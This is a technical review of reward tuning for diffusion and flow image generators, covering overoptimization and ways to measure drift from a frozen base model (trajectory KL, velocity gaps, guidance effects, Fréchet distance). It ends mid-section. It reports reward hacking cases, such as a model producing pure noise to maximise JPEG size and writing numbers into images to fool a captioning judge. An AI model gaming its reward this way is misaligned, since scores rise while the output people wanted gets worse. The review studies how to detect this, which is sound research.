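# Distance from the base model as a sign of overoptimization in image generators

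## Reward tuning of image generators and why distance from the base model is watched

Reward tuning trains an image generator further so that its pictures score higher on an automatic measure, such as a program's estimate of how much people will like them. Some of the resulting change in the pictures is the improvement the developers wanted, but some can come from flaws in the measure, in which case the score rises while the pictures get no better, or get worse. Researchers therefore compare the tuned model with the base model, a frozen copy of the generator from before any reward tuning, and treat a large distance between the two as a warning that the measure may no longer be a good guide.

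### From noise to image

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from an array of Gaussian noise and turn it into an image over a few dozen steps. In many systems, the array holds a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder converts to pixels at the end.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding known amounts of noise to real images and teaching a network to predict that noise. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes generation as a series of steps that starts from pure noise, x_T. At each step, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner array, xₜ₋₁, from a Gaussian distribution. The network's noise prediction determines only the centre of this Gaussian, because its width follows a preset schedule. After T steps (often 50), the array x₀ is the finished image.

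A flow model has a different training target. Developers mix an image x₀ with noise ε in proportions set by a time t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Along this straight path the velocity is always ε − x₀, and the network learns to predict it from xₜ, t and the prompt. Many pairs of image and noise could have produced the same xₜ, so the best prediction is the average of all the velocities compatible with it, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains. To generate an image, the sampler starts at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until it reaches t = 0. Near pure noise, the prediction leads towards a blurry average of the images the prompt could describe. As t falls, fewer images remain compatible with xₜ and the prediction sharpens.

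*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) treats flow matching as one kind of diffusion model, and for most purposes the difference is small, except in the use of randomness. A standard flow sampler draws noise only at the start, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. Reinforcement learning works by trying out different actions, so in *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had to add fresh noise at every step to train such a model this way.

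Nearly all of these systems also use classifier-free guidance, a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the developers blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. At sampling time the two predictions combine as

guided prediction = w·(prediction with prompt) + (1 − w)·(prediction without prompt)

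With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. With w = 5, it gives five times the prediction with the prompt minus four times the prediction without it, which exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. Ho and Salimans define the weight as w − 1. Raising the weight improves individual images but reduces diversity, meaning how much a model's images for one prompt differ from each other. Guidance can therefore narrow a model's output without any reward tuning, so a fair comparison of a tuned model with its base model must use the same guidance weight for both.

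### How reward tuning works

The developers choose a reward function r, which takes an image and usually its prompt and returns a number. They then repeatedly generate a batch of images, score them, and adjust the network to make high scores more likely.

One way to make the adjustment is the policy gradient, which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied to diffusion models under the name DDPO. Nobody can easily compute the probability of a whole image, but each denoising step is a draw from a known Gaussian, and the probability of that draw is simple to write down. For a prompt c, the update follows

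∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

For each image, the method finds the change to the network that would make the image's denoising steps more probable, and weights that change by the image's score. Liu and colleagues generate a group of images for each prompt, subtract the group's mean score from each image's score, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation, so an image counts as good only relative to the others in its group. The method needs only a number from the reward, so the reward can be a file size or an object count.

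If the reward is a neural network, developers can instead compute gradients through it to learn how each part of the image should change to score higher. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *ImageReward* with a method called ReFL. It runs the denoising to a randomly chosen late step, between steps 30 and 40 of 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that one step. They chose late steps because images predicted before about step 15 all scored low, and the scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones only after step 30. Developers can also pass gradients back through all the denoising steps, but Fan and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of memory and can be numerically unstable.

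Some newer methods retrain the model on its own images with the ordinary flow-matching loss, weighting each image by its relative score, instead of using step-by-step probabilities. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that these methods train up to about 50 times faster.

### What the common rewards check

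The aesthetic score measures general visual appeal, using a small predictor that the organisation LAION trained on 176,000 human ratings of images. Black and colleagues point out that the highest-rated images in its training data are mostly artworks. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, according to *ReNO* (2024), so an attractive image can score well even if it doesn't match the prompt.

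ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) all predict which of several images for the same prompt a person would prefer. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues hired annotators to rate images on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness and then rank them, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) built PickScore from more than half a million examples supplied by users of a web application as they made pictures for themselves. The dataset behind version 2 of HPS holds 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs, according to *BalancedDPO* (2025). On test pairs, ImageReward picked the human favourite 65% of the time and the aesthetic score did so 57% of the time. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs.

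Other rewards follow rules. GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes" and runs an object detector on the resulting image to check whether the right objects are present in the right number, colour and position. Its results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The detector can make mistakes on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same type. These mistakes matter more now that generators do well on the test. In *EPIC* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. Another reward, text-reading accuracy, checks lettering. Liu and colleagues ask for a sign with certain words, use software to read the sign in the image, and divide the number of character edits needed to correct it by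 the length of the requested text. The score is 1 minus this fraction, with a minimum of zero, so a sign reading OPFN instead of OPEN would get 0.75.

### Overoptimization and reward hacking

Each of these numbers becomes a proxy reward when training maximises it, because it stands in for what people want from an image. Developers use proxies because collecting human feedback during training is impractical, as *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes. To check whether the images really improved, they use a held-out score, which is any score or human judgement not used in training. For example, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trains on the aesthetic score and checks the images with ImageReward and CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image fits its prompt.

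Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward stops corresponding to better images. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or worsens. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes this in practical terms as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse.

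Black and colleagues published two early cases, both with the 2022-era generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. In one, the reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression, with the image dimensions fixed, so pictures that were harder to compress scored higher. At first the tuned model produced animals with sharp edges and fine-grained texture. With more training the animals disappeared and only high-frequency noise was left. Noise scored well because random detail is the hardest thing to compress and the reward did not require the picture to show anything.

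The other case involved counting. The prompts specified how many animals to show. A vision-language model called LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The tuned model learned to add text to its images. One showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the number, a known weakness of such models, so the image received the reward meant for one with six turtles.

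In a milder case from the same paper, Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward and tracked its aesthetic score, which was held out from training. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 queries to the reward, which they read as the start of significant overoptimization. For the showcase images in their main experiments, however, they had no automatic test for overoptimization, so they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before it began to deteriorate.

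When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures of animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes for matching their prompts, the images depicted the prompts much more faithfully. Nearly all of them also became cartoon-like or artistic, which nobody had asked for. Drift here means any change in the tuned model's outputs relative to the base model's, so it includes the better match and the cartoon style as well as the noise and the misspelled numbers. Drift alone was therefore not a sign of trouble in these experiments.

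### The same failures across rewards

Sophisticated rewards can be hacked as well as crude ones like file size. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on the generator Janus-Pro, training it separately on HPS, an object detector (Grounding DINO), a language-model judge of fit to the prompt, and HPS and the detector together. Each reward mostly raised the scores related to it and left the others flat or falling. Training on HPS gave vivid, oversaturated pictures with weaker composition, and the metrics began to collapse after roughly 1,200 steps. The detector and the language-model judge led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Under every reward, including the combination, the images showed structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merging into a bear's head.

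To find out why training did not remove such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts. They then counted how often each scorer preferred the clean image, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward (general quality and fit to the prompt) | 65% |
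| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 58% |
| HPS | 53% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | 42% |

The detector's 58% overstates how well it performs, because it gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. If a scorer cannot tell a well-formed hand from a mangled one, tuning a model on its scores will not teach the model to draw well-formed hands.

The study is stronger evidence about the rewards than about diffusion models, because Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. Tuning also did not always make the models worse. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rates realism, the smaller Janus-Pro's score rose under every reward, for example from 0.36 to 0.45 under HPS. The larger version started at 0.55 and fell to 0.47 under HPS and 0.52 under the detector, but rose to 0.58 under the language-model judge. The smaller,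 weaker model apparently had so much room to improve that even flawed rewards helped it.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

For a single prompt a generator has a whole distribution of possible images, some likelier than others. The standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned model P and a base model Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

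where the sum runs over all outcomes x. Suppose that for the prompt "a wolf" there are only two outcomes, a photograph and a drawing, and that the base model produces each half the time. After tuning, 90% of the outputs are drawings. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the tuned model produced nothing but drawings it would be ln 2, about 0.69, and if both models always behaved alike it would be zero. Order matters: with P and Q swapped, the 90% case comes to 0.51. An outcome that the tuned model produces and the base model never does makes KL(P‖Q) infinite. The number also carries no verdict on quality, since a shift to 90% photographs gives exactly the same 0.37.

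The probability of a finished image is a sum over every denoising path that could have led to it. This sum is impractical to compute for real images, and Fan and colleagues note that it has no known closed form. Researchers can instead work with the individual denoising steps, whose Gauss distributions are known, or compare the images themselves without using probabilities.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because shifting a photograph slightly changes almost every pixel, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Researchers instead use neural networks that respond to content. Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into object categories, turns an image into a list of internal activations that summarise its content. CLIP maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. DINOv2 computes a vector from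 the image alone and was trained without captions or labels. LPIPS measures the distance between two images as a weighted sum of the differences between their activations in an image-recognition network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. DreamSim also measures the distance between two images, using vectors trained to agree with human judgements of visual similarity.

Distance from the base model is an appealing warning sign because measuring it doesn't require anyone to judge which images are good. Human comparison is the accepted standard for judging generators, but it is slow and expensive; the annotation for ImageReward alone took two months. A second reward is easy to compute, but it helps only if it works where the first one fails, and several commonly used rewards did little better than chance on Hong and colleagues' artifact pairs. A second reward can also be too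 similar to the first. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore with no penalty on distance from the base model, the images for a given prompt became nearly identical, yet held-out quality scores held up, probably because those scores overlap with PickScore. Computing a distance requires the frozen base model, a list of prompts and, for some measures, one of the networks above. Developers can do this at any point in training and for any proxy reward, including one like file size that has no obvious second score to check it against.

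## The KL bound along the denoising trajectory

The output KL is the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' distributions over finished images, regardless of the denoising steps that produced them. Fan and colleagues contrast this with language models, where developers compute the KL over the whole sequence of tokens, which is the text people read. People don't see the half-denoised arrays that precede an image, so Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise only differences in the finished image. They could only use an upper bound on the output KL, and most later work on image generators uses the same bound or a simplified version of it.

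### Why the output KL is hard to compute

The output KL depends on the probability (strictly, the probability density) that each model gives to a finished image. For the tuned model P and a prompt c, this is

P(x₀ | c) = ∫ P(x_T) · ∏ₜ P(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) dx₁ … dx_T

Each factor is a Gaussian that is easy to evaluate, but the integral runs over all possible values of every intermediate array. Stable Diffusion v1.5, the generator in Fan and colleagues' experiments, represents a 512 × 512 pixel image as a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. With 50 steps, the integral has 819,200 variables.

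Random sampling does not help much. One could run the tuned model to x₁ many times and average the probability that the last step produces the image in question, but nearly all of those runs would lead to a different image and contribute almost nothing to the average.

For flow models with a deterministic sampler, another approach is to track how the probability changes along a path by estimating how strongly the velocity field pushes neighbouring points apart. Liu and colleagues avoid this calculation because it takes a lot of computation.

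### Deriving the bound

The probability of a whole path, from the starting noise x_T through every intermediate array to the image x₀, is much easier to compute because it is a product of known Gaussians, with no integral. We can therefore compute the KL between the two models' distributions over paths, and there are two ways to split it up.

One way follows the order of generation. Both models draw x_T from the same Gaussian, so the starting noise cancels when one path probability is divided by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum of one term per step:

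log [P(path) / Q(path)] = Σₜ log [P(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / Q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

where Q is the base model. Averaging over paths that the tuned model generates turns each term into a KL between two Gaussians, averaged over the arrays xₜ that the tuned model reaches. The total is the trajectory KL.

The other way starts from the finished image. The probability of a path equals the probability of its image multiplied by the probability of having taken that particular route to it. Taking logarithms and averaging as before gives

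trajectory KL = output KL + E[ KL( P(x₁…x_T | x₀, c) ‖ Q(x₁…x_T | x₀, c) ) ]

with the average over the tuned model's images. The last term compares the routes by which the two models reach the same image. A KL divergence is never negative, so the output KL can't exceed the trajectory KL:

KL( P(x₀ | c) ‖ Q(x₀ | c) ) ≤ Σₜ E[ KL( P(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ‖ Q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ) ]

This is Lemma 4.2 of Fan and colleagues' paper, where both sides are also averaged over prompts. Their proof uses the data processing inequality, the rule that discarding information (here, all the intermediate arrays) never increases a KL divergence. The decomposition gives the same result and also identifies what the bound adds. Passaro and colleagues write out the decomposition for a tuned and a base model. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues,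 2024) uses the same identity for ordinary diffusion training, with the process that adds noise to real images replacing one of the models.

The bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are equal, when the denoising trajectories leading to any given image have the same conditional probabilities under both models. The tuned model may still generate some images more or less often than the base model does.

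A small trajectory KL limits how much the distribution of images can differ between the two models. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL is D, the probability of any yes-or-no property can differ by at most √(D/2). For example, if the trajectory KL is 0.02, the share of images with a cartoon style or six fingers can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The bound also holds for the decoded pixels, by the data processing inequality. It is uninformative once D reaches 2, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, and a large trajectory KL does not show that the images have changed at all.

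### A two-step example

The difference is easy to see in a generator that produces a single number. Suppose the base model draws a starting value from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then takes two steps that each add independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Its output has mean 0 and variance 3.

Suppose tuning adds a constant shift to each step. Shifting a Gaussian of variance 1 by 1 in either direction produces a KL of 1²/2 = 0.5, so two such shifts give a trajectory KL of 1. The output KL depends on whether the shifts cancel, because two Gaussians with variance 3 whose means differ by m have a KL of m²/6.

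| Shifts in the tuned model | Output mean | Trajectory KL | Output KL | Difference due to routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, then −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, then +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

With shifts of +1 and −1, the middle value is higher than the base model's on average, but the outputs are identical in distribution. The whole trajectory KL comes from shifts that cancel out. Someone who saw only the trajectory KL could not tell this harmless model from the one whose output had moved by 2. An image generator could do something similar by exaggerating contrast in early steps and undoing it later.

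### Computing the KL at each step

The two models' Gaussian steps usually differ only in their centres and share the variance σₜ² in every coordinate, so the KL between them has a simple form:

KL at step t = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² / (2σₜ²)

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the centres that the two models predict from the same xₜ, and the double bars denote the length of their difference, taken over all coordinates.

In a diffusion model, each centre comes from a noise prediction ε. The model's noise schedule consists of numbers βₜ, the variance of the noise that training adds at step t. Writing αₜ for 1 − βₜ and ᾱₜ for the product α₁·α₂·…·αₜ, the standard formula in Fan and colleagues' paper is

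μ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − βₜ·ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ) )

Both models start from the same xₜ, so it drops out of the difference, leaving

KL at step t = βₜ² / (2σₜ²·αₜ·(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ‖ε_P − ε_Q‖²

The fraction in front weights the steps very differently. With the common choice σₜ² = βₜ, it is about 1/2 at the last denoising step and about β_T/2 at the first. If β_T is 0.02, the same difference between the networks' predictions counts roughly 50 times as much at the end of generation as at the beginning. Another common choice of variance makes the last step noiseless, so the formula is undefined there.

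For flow models, Liu and colleagues' random sampler moves through time in steps of length Δt and adds noise of strength σₜ. The KL at a step is

KL at step t = (Δt/2) · ( σₜ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σₜ )² · ‖v_P − v_Q‖²

where v_P and v_Q are the two velocity predictions. They set σₜ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with a single adjustable noise level a. Substituting this separates the formula into parts:

KL at step t = (Δt/2) · (1 − t)/t · (1/a + a/2)² · ‖v_P − v_Q‖²

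The last factor, the velocity gap, is the only one that depends on what the networks have learned.

To estimate the trajectory KL, a developer uses the tuned model and the random sampler to generate images for a list of prompts, and saves every intermediate array. The developer then runs the frozen base model on each saved array, with the same prompt and step, and puts both models' predictions into the formula. Adding the results across steps gives one value per image, and the average over images and prompts is the estimate. If the base model had generated the arrays, the same procedure would estimate KL(Q‖P), the divergence in the opposite order. To save computation, the developer can evaluate a few randomly chosen steps and scale up the result.

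A cruder estimate averages the logarithm of P(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / Q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) over the sampled arrays. It has the same expected value as the closed form, but sampling adds a lot of noise that the closed form avoids. For a step whose true KL is 0.005, individual values have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 20 times the true KL, and nearly half of them are negative.

Reported values also depend on whether the step KLs are summed or averaged. Liu and colleagues train with 10 steps and average the step KLs in their objective, so the KL in that objective is a tenth of the trajectory KL.

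When the trajectory KL is used as a penalty during training, its exact gradient has two terms. One accounts for how a change to the network alters its predictions at a given array, and the other for how that change alters which arrays the sampler reaches later. Fan and colleagues keep only the first term, because the second takes a lot of computation and training worked well without it. Their penalty therefore pushes the tuned model's predictions towards the base model's at the arrays the sampler reaches, but does not steer the sampler towards arrays where the predictions already match.

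### How the size of the number misleads

KL values computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. In the earlier example of photographs and drawings, the largest possible shift from an even split gave 0.69 nats. Values for real latents can be thousands of times larger, even for slight changes.

If a latent has 16,384 coordinates and the noise at one step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the tuned and base models' centres might differ by 0.01 in every coordinate, a tenth of that standard deviation. The squared length of the difference is then 16,384 × 0.0001 = 1.64, and dividing by twice the noise variance, 2 × 0.01, gives a KL of about 82 nats. Fifty such steps would add up to about 4,100 nats. The KL in any single coordinate is only 0.005 nats per step, which is the figure that software would report if it averaged over coordinates instead of summing.

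The figure of 82 nats is correct. With so many coordinates, a statistical test could tell the two Gaussians apart almost every time. But a person looking at the images may not see a difference this small in each coordinate. The total KL also grows with the size of the latent, so a model that works at a higher resolution will have a larger KL for the same change per coordinate.

The noise level has a similar effect, which is easy to see in the separated form of Liu and colleagues' formula. The factor (1/a + a/2)² multiplies the KL of every step:

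| Noise level a | (1/a + a/2)² | Relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 50.5 |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.16 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| √2 | 2 | 1 |

At any given t, the same velocity gap thus yields about 32 times the KL at noise level 0.1 as at 0.7. Two teams could tune identical models, use different noise levels, and report KL values that differ by more than a factor of ten.

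As *a* approaches zero, the KL grows without limit. A deterministic step lands on a single point, and two models that land on different points, however close, have an infinite KL. This is a property of the measure, and the two models' distributions over finished images can still overlap almost completely. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, note the same breakdown when developers use the steps to estimate an image's probability. Methods that train with a deterministic sampler therefore need some other measure of distance.

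The number of steps matters less in the flow formula. Each step's KL is proportional to Δt, so twice as many steps of half the length give about the same total. But when a velocity gap occurs matters a great deal, because the formula includes the factor (1 − t)/t. This factor is 9 at t = 0.1, where the image is nearly finished, and 0.11 at t = 0.9, where it is still mostly noise, so the same gap contributes 81 times as much to the KL at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

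### The noise schedule and Adjoint Matching

Liu and colleagues designed their random sampler so that the noise level doesn't affect the distribution of images, provided that each network predicts exactly the average velocity for the images its own model produces and the sampler takes very small steps. Under these conditions, the output KL is the same for every a, but the trajectory KL varies with the factor in the table. The trajectory KL is therefore closest to the output KL at a = √2, where that factor is smallest.

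At a = √2, the sampler is the exact reverse of a process that gradually adds noise to a finished image. That process is the same for both models, so given the same image they have the same distribution over trajectories, and the trajectory KL equals the output KL. Choi and colleagues use this schedule when they estimate an image's probability from its trajectory, because the part they leave out then doesn't depend on the network. At other noise levels the trajectory KL overstates the output KL, by about 60% at 0.7 and by a factor of about 50 at 0.1, as the last column of the table shows. These figures are only a guide for real models, because reward training doesn't necessarily keep a network's predictions equal to those averages, and so tuned networks don't meet the assumption exactly.

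Researchers call the schedule memoryless because the finished image is statistically independent of the noise it started from. It is central to Adjoint Matching, a tuning method that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Passaro and colleagues summarise it, the method treats tuning as a control problem in which the tuned model can steer away from the base model's path at each step to reach images with a higher reward, but is penalised for doing so. With a memoryless schedule, the best solution to this problem also gives the best trade-off between reward and output KL.

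Other schedules can lead to a different solution, as the two-step example shows. Suppose the reward rises by 2/3 for each unit increase in the output. If the penalty is the output KL, moving the mean by m adds 2m/3 to the reward and m²/6 to the penalty, so the best choice is m = 2. If the penalty is the trajectory KL, a shift of s at one step adds 2s/3 to the reward and s²/2 to the penalty. The best shift is then 2/3 at each step, which moves the mean by only 1.33 in total.

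The cause is the starting value, which contributes a third of the output's variance. To shift the output with the least KL divergence, the tuned model would have to shift the starting value as well as the steps, but it must draw that value from the same Gaussian as the base model. Under a memoryless schedule, the starting noise has no influence on the result, so keeping its distribution fixed does not increase the divergence needed. Passaro and colleagues show that the best tuned process preserves the base model's paths to each image, and their argument also requires a memoryless schedule when both models must start from the same noise distribution.

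### The velocity gap and its names

Many methods skip the trajectory KL and use only the velocity gap. They take a finished image from the tuned model, mix it with fresh noise at a random time t, and compare the tuned and base models' velocity predictions for the noisy image. This requires no saved denoising trajectories and works with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

The velocity gap goes by several names. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (March 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues write their penalty as a KL divergence, approximate it by the velocity gap, and set the weight for each time t to 1 for simplicity. Another method, ORW-CFM-W2, uses the same unweighted gap, and the "W2" in its name stands for the Wasserstein-2 distance. Passaro and colleagues call the gap a velocity anchor. They also put several methods into a common notation, which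 shows how much the time weights vary. RAM and AdvantageFlow, both from 2026, weight the gap by 2t and t² respectively.

| Weight on the velocity gap | Used in | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − t)/t | Trajectory KL | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Zhu and colleagues, ORW-CFM-W2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2t | RAM, Passaro and colleagues | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| t² | AdvantageFlow | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

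The trajectory KL gives t = 0.1 a weight 81 times that of t = 0.9, and AdvantageFlow's weighting exactly reverses this ratio. The sampler settles fine detail late, at low t, so a tuned model that changed only fine detail could have a large trajectory KL but a tiny gap under AdvantageFlow's weighting.

The weight (1 − t)/t can make training unstable, which is one reason to drop it. Choi and colleagues compared six ways of estimating an image's probability from the network's prediction errors. The four without this weight trained stably and performed well, while the two with it did not. Their experiment concerned the reward part of the training objective and did not test whether the weight is wrong for measuring distance.

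Without the weight, the gap no longer gives a useful bound on the output KL. The factor (1 − t)/t grows without limit as t approaches 0, so a small unweighted gap concentrated near the end of generation can accompany a very large trajectory KL. If a sampler takes ten equal steps and last evaluates the network at t = 0.1, the factor never exceeds 9, and multiplying the gap by 9 and by the noise-level factor restores a bound. Finer steps require a larger multiplier. The bound also requires measuring the gap on the noisy arrays that the tuned model passes through during generation. Adding noise to finished images gives the same distribution of arrays only if the network's predictions match its own output.

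The Wasserstein-2 distance is found by pairing each image from the tuned model with one from the base model so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then taking the square root of that average. Unlike the KL, it stays finite when the two models produce slightly different points, so it suits deterministic samplers.

The velocity gap does bound this distance, under certain conditions. Let both models start from the same noise and follow their deterministic paths, which gives one possible pairing of their images. The paths separate because the networks disagree, and then separate further because the base network receives a different array from the one on the tuned model's path. If the base network's velocity changes by at most L times the distance between two arrays, then

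W₂² ≤ e^(2L) · ∫ E‖v_P − v_Q‖² dt

where the average runs over arrays on the tuned model's path. The constant L is hard to establish for a large network, and the bound is very sensitive to it. For L = 5, the multiplier is about 22,000. The unweighted gap is therefore better described as a quantity that limits the Wasserstein-2 distance than as an estimate of it.

Neither bound holds in reverse. Passaro and colleagues object that the velocity gap penalises changes in how the model samples even when the distribution of its images stays the same, and they add a penalty computed on sets of generated images.

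Fan and colleagues had used a related gap for supervised tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of the base model's own images. The noisy arrays there come from these images, so the gap relates to KL(Q‖P), the opposite order from their lemma. Their derivation applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which is not valid in general, but the result holds on average if the base network's predictions are exact.

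Zhu and colleagues also estimate the ratio P/Q for individual images. They add noise to an image, measure how well each network predicts the true velocity ε − x₀, and subtract one squared error from the other. If the tuned network has the smaller error, tuning has probably made the image more likely. With suitable time weights, each error gives a bound on the corresponding model's log-probability, but the difference between the two bounds does not bound log(P/Q).

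### Comparing with or without guidance

Classifier-free guidance changes the base distribution that the formulas above compare the tuned model with. Suppose a developer applies guidance with weight w to both models, and tuning has changed only the predictions made with the prompt. The guided predictions then differ by w times as much as they would at a weight of 1, so the KL at each step is w² times as large. At a weight of 4.5, the same change to the network gives about 20 times the KL.

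Many recent methods train the tuned model to work without guidance, because guidance doubles the cost of sampling. The base model is much weaker in that mode. Choi and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both ways:

| Score | Base model without guidance | Base model with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Text-reading accuracy | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 |

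Without guidance, the base model is a poor standard of normal behaviour. A tuned model that only learned to reproduce the guided base model's images would be far from the unguided model, and a developer might mistake this distance for a sign of overoptimization. A penalty on the distance would pull the tuned model back towards worse images.

Zhu and colleagues therefore compare the unguided tuned model with the base model guided at weight 4.5. Without the reward, their penalty would only train the network to produce guided predictions in a single pass. The penalty is stronger for images with a high reward, where they expect reward exploitation to be more likely, and weaker for images that still need correcting.

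The rest of their method, Centered Reward Distillation, relies on a property of the best trade-off between reward and output KL. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the trade-off satisfies

r(x₀, c) = β · log [P(x₀ | c) / Q(x₀ | c)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant is impractical to compute, but it is the same for all images generated from one prompt. Subtracting each side's average over those images removes the constant, and Zhu and colleagues train the network to make the two sides match.

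With GenEval as the reward, their model raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.93. Its held-out scores also improved, the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.44 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.98. DiffusionNFT, a rival method whose published objective doesn't penalize distance from the original base model, reached 0.92 on GenEval but lowered ImageReward to 0.63. These results are encouraging for the guided reference, but the methods differ in several other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from guidance.

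Tuning had also not fully replaced guidance. When Zhu and colleagues sampled the tuned model with a guidance weight of 3, ImageReward rose further, to 1.10, while GenEval fell to 0.92. A distance computed for the tuned model without guidance doesn't describe the images it makes with guidance.

### Frozen and moving references

Some methods replace the reference during training with a more recent copy of the tuned model or a running average of its weights. Passaro and colleagues note that the main experiments for AWM use a running average instead of the original base model. GARDO resets its reference periodically. A KL computed against a moving reference measures how much the model has changed recently, which may be much less than its total drift from the base model.

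Zhu and colleagues work out what happens in an idealised case. If training finds the best trade-off in each round and the result becomes the reference for the next one, then after K rounds

P_K(x₀ | c) ∝ P₀(x₀ | c) · exp( K · r(x₀, c) / β )

where P₀ is the original base model. Ten rounds have the same effect as a single round with a penalty one tenth as strong. As K grows, the model concentrates on whatever images have the highest proxy reward, including any that score highly only because of a flaw in it.

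The photograph-and-drawing example shows that the KL from a moving reference can stay small while the model drifts far from the base model. In this example, the base model produces each kind half the time, drawings get a reward of 1 and photographs 0, and β is 2. After one round, 62% of the images are drawings, and the KL from the base model is 0.03. After ten rounds, 99.3% are drawings, and the KL from the original base model is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69, although no round moved the model by more than 0.03 from its reference at the time.

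Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their method uses a moving reference for the ratio P/Q and the frozen, guided base model for the penalty. In a run that rewarded legible text, letting the moving reference follow the tuned model quickly made the reward rise faster, but the distance from the original base model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed into plain lettering on flat backgrounds. A slowly changing running average delays this growth in distance but does not prevent it. Developers who keep the original weights can measure the tuned model's distance from the base model at any point, whatever reference the training uses.

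## Distances between sets of images in a feature space

A set distance compares only finished images, whereas the trajectory KL and the velocity gap compare the two networks step by step and can be large even when the finished images have not changed. The developer generates a set of images with each model, runs both sets through an encoder (a network such as Inception or DINOv2 that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features), and measures how far apart the two sets of features are. This works with any sampler and requires no probabilities. The result depends on the formula, the encoder, the number of images and whether the developer treats each prompt separately.

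### The Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a tuned model P and a base model Q it is

FD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2·(Σ_Q^½ · Σ_P · Σ_Q^½)^½ )

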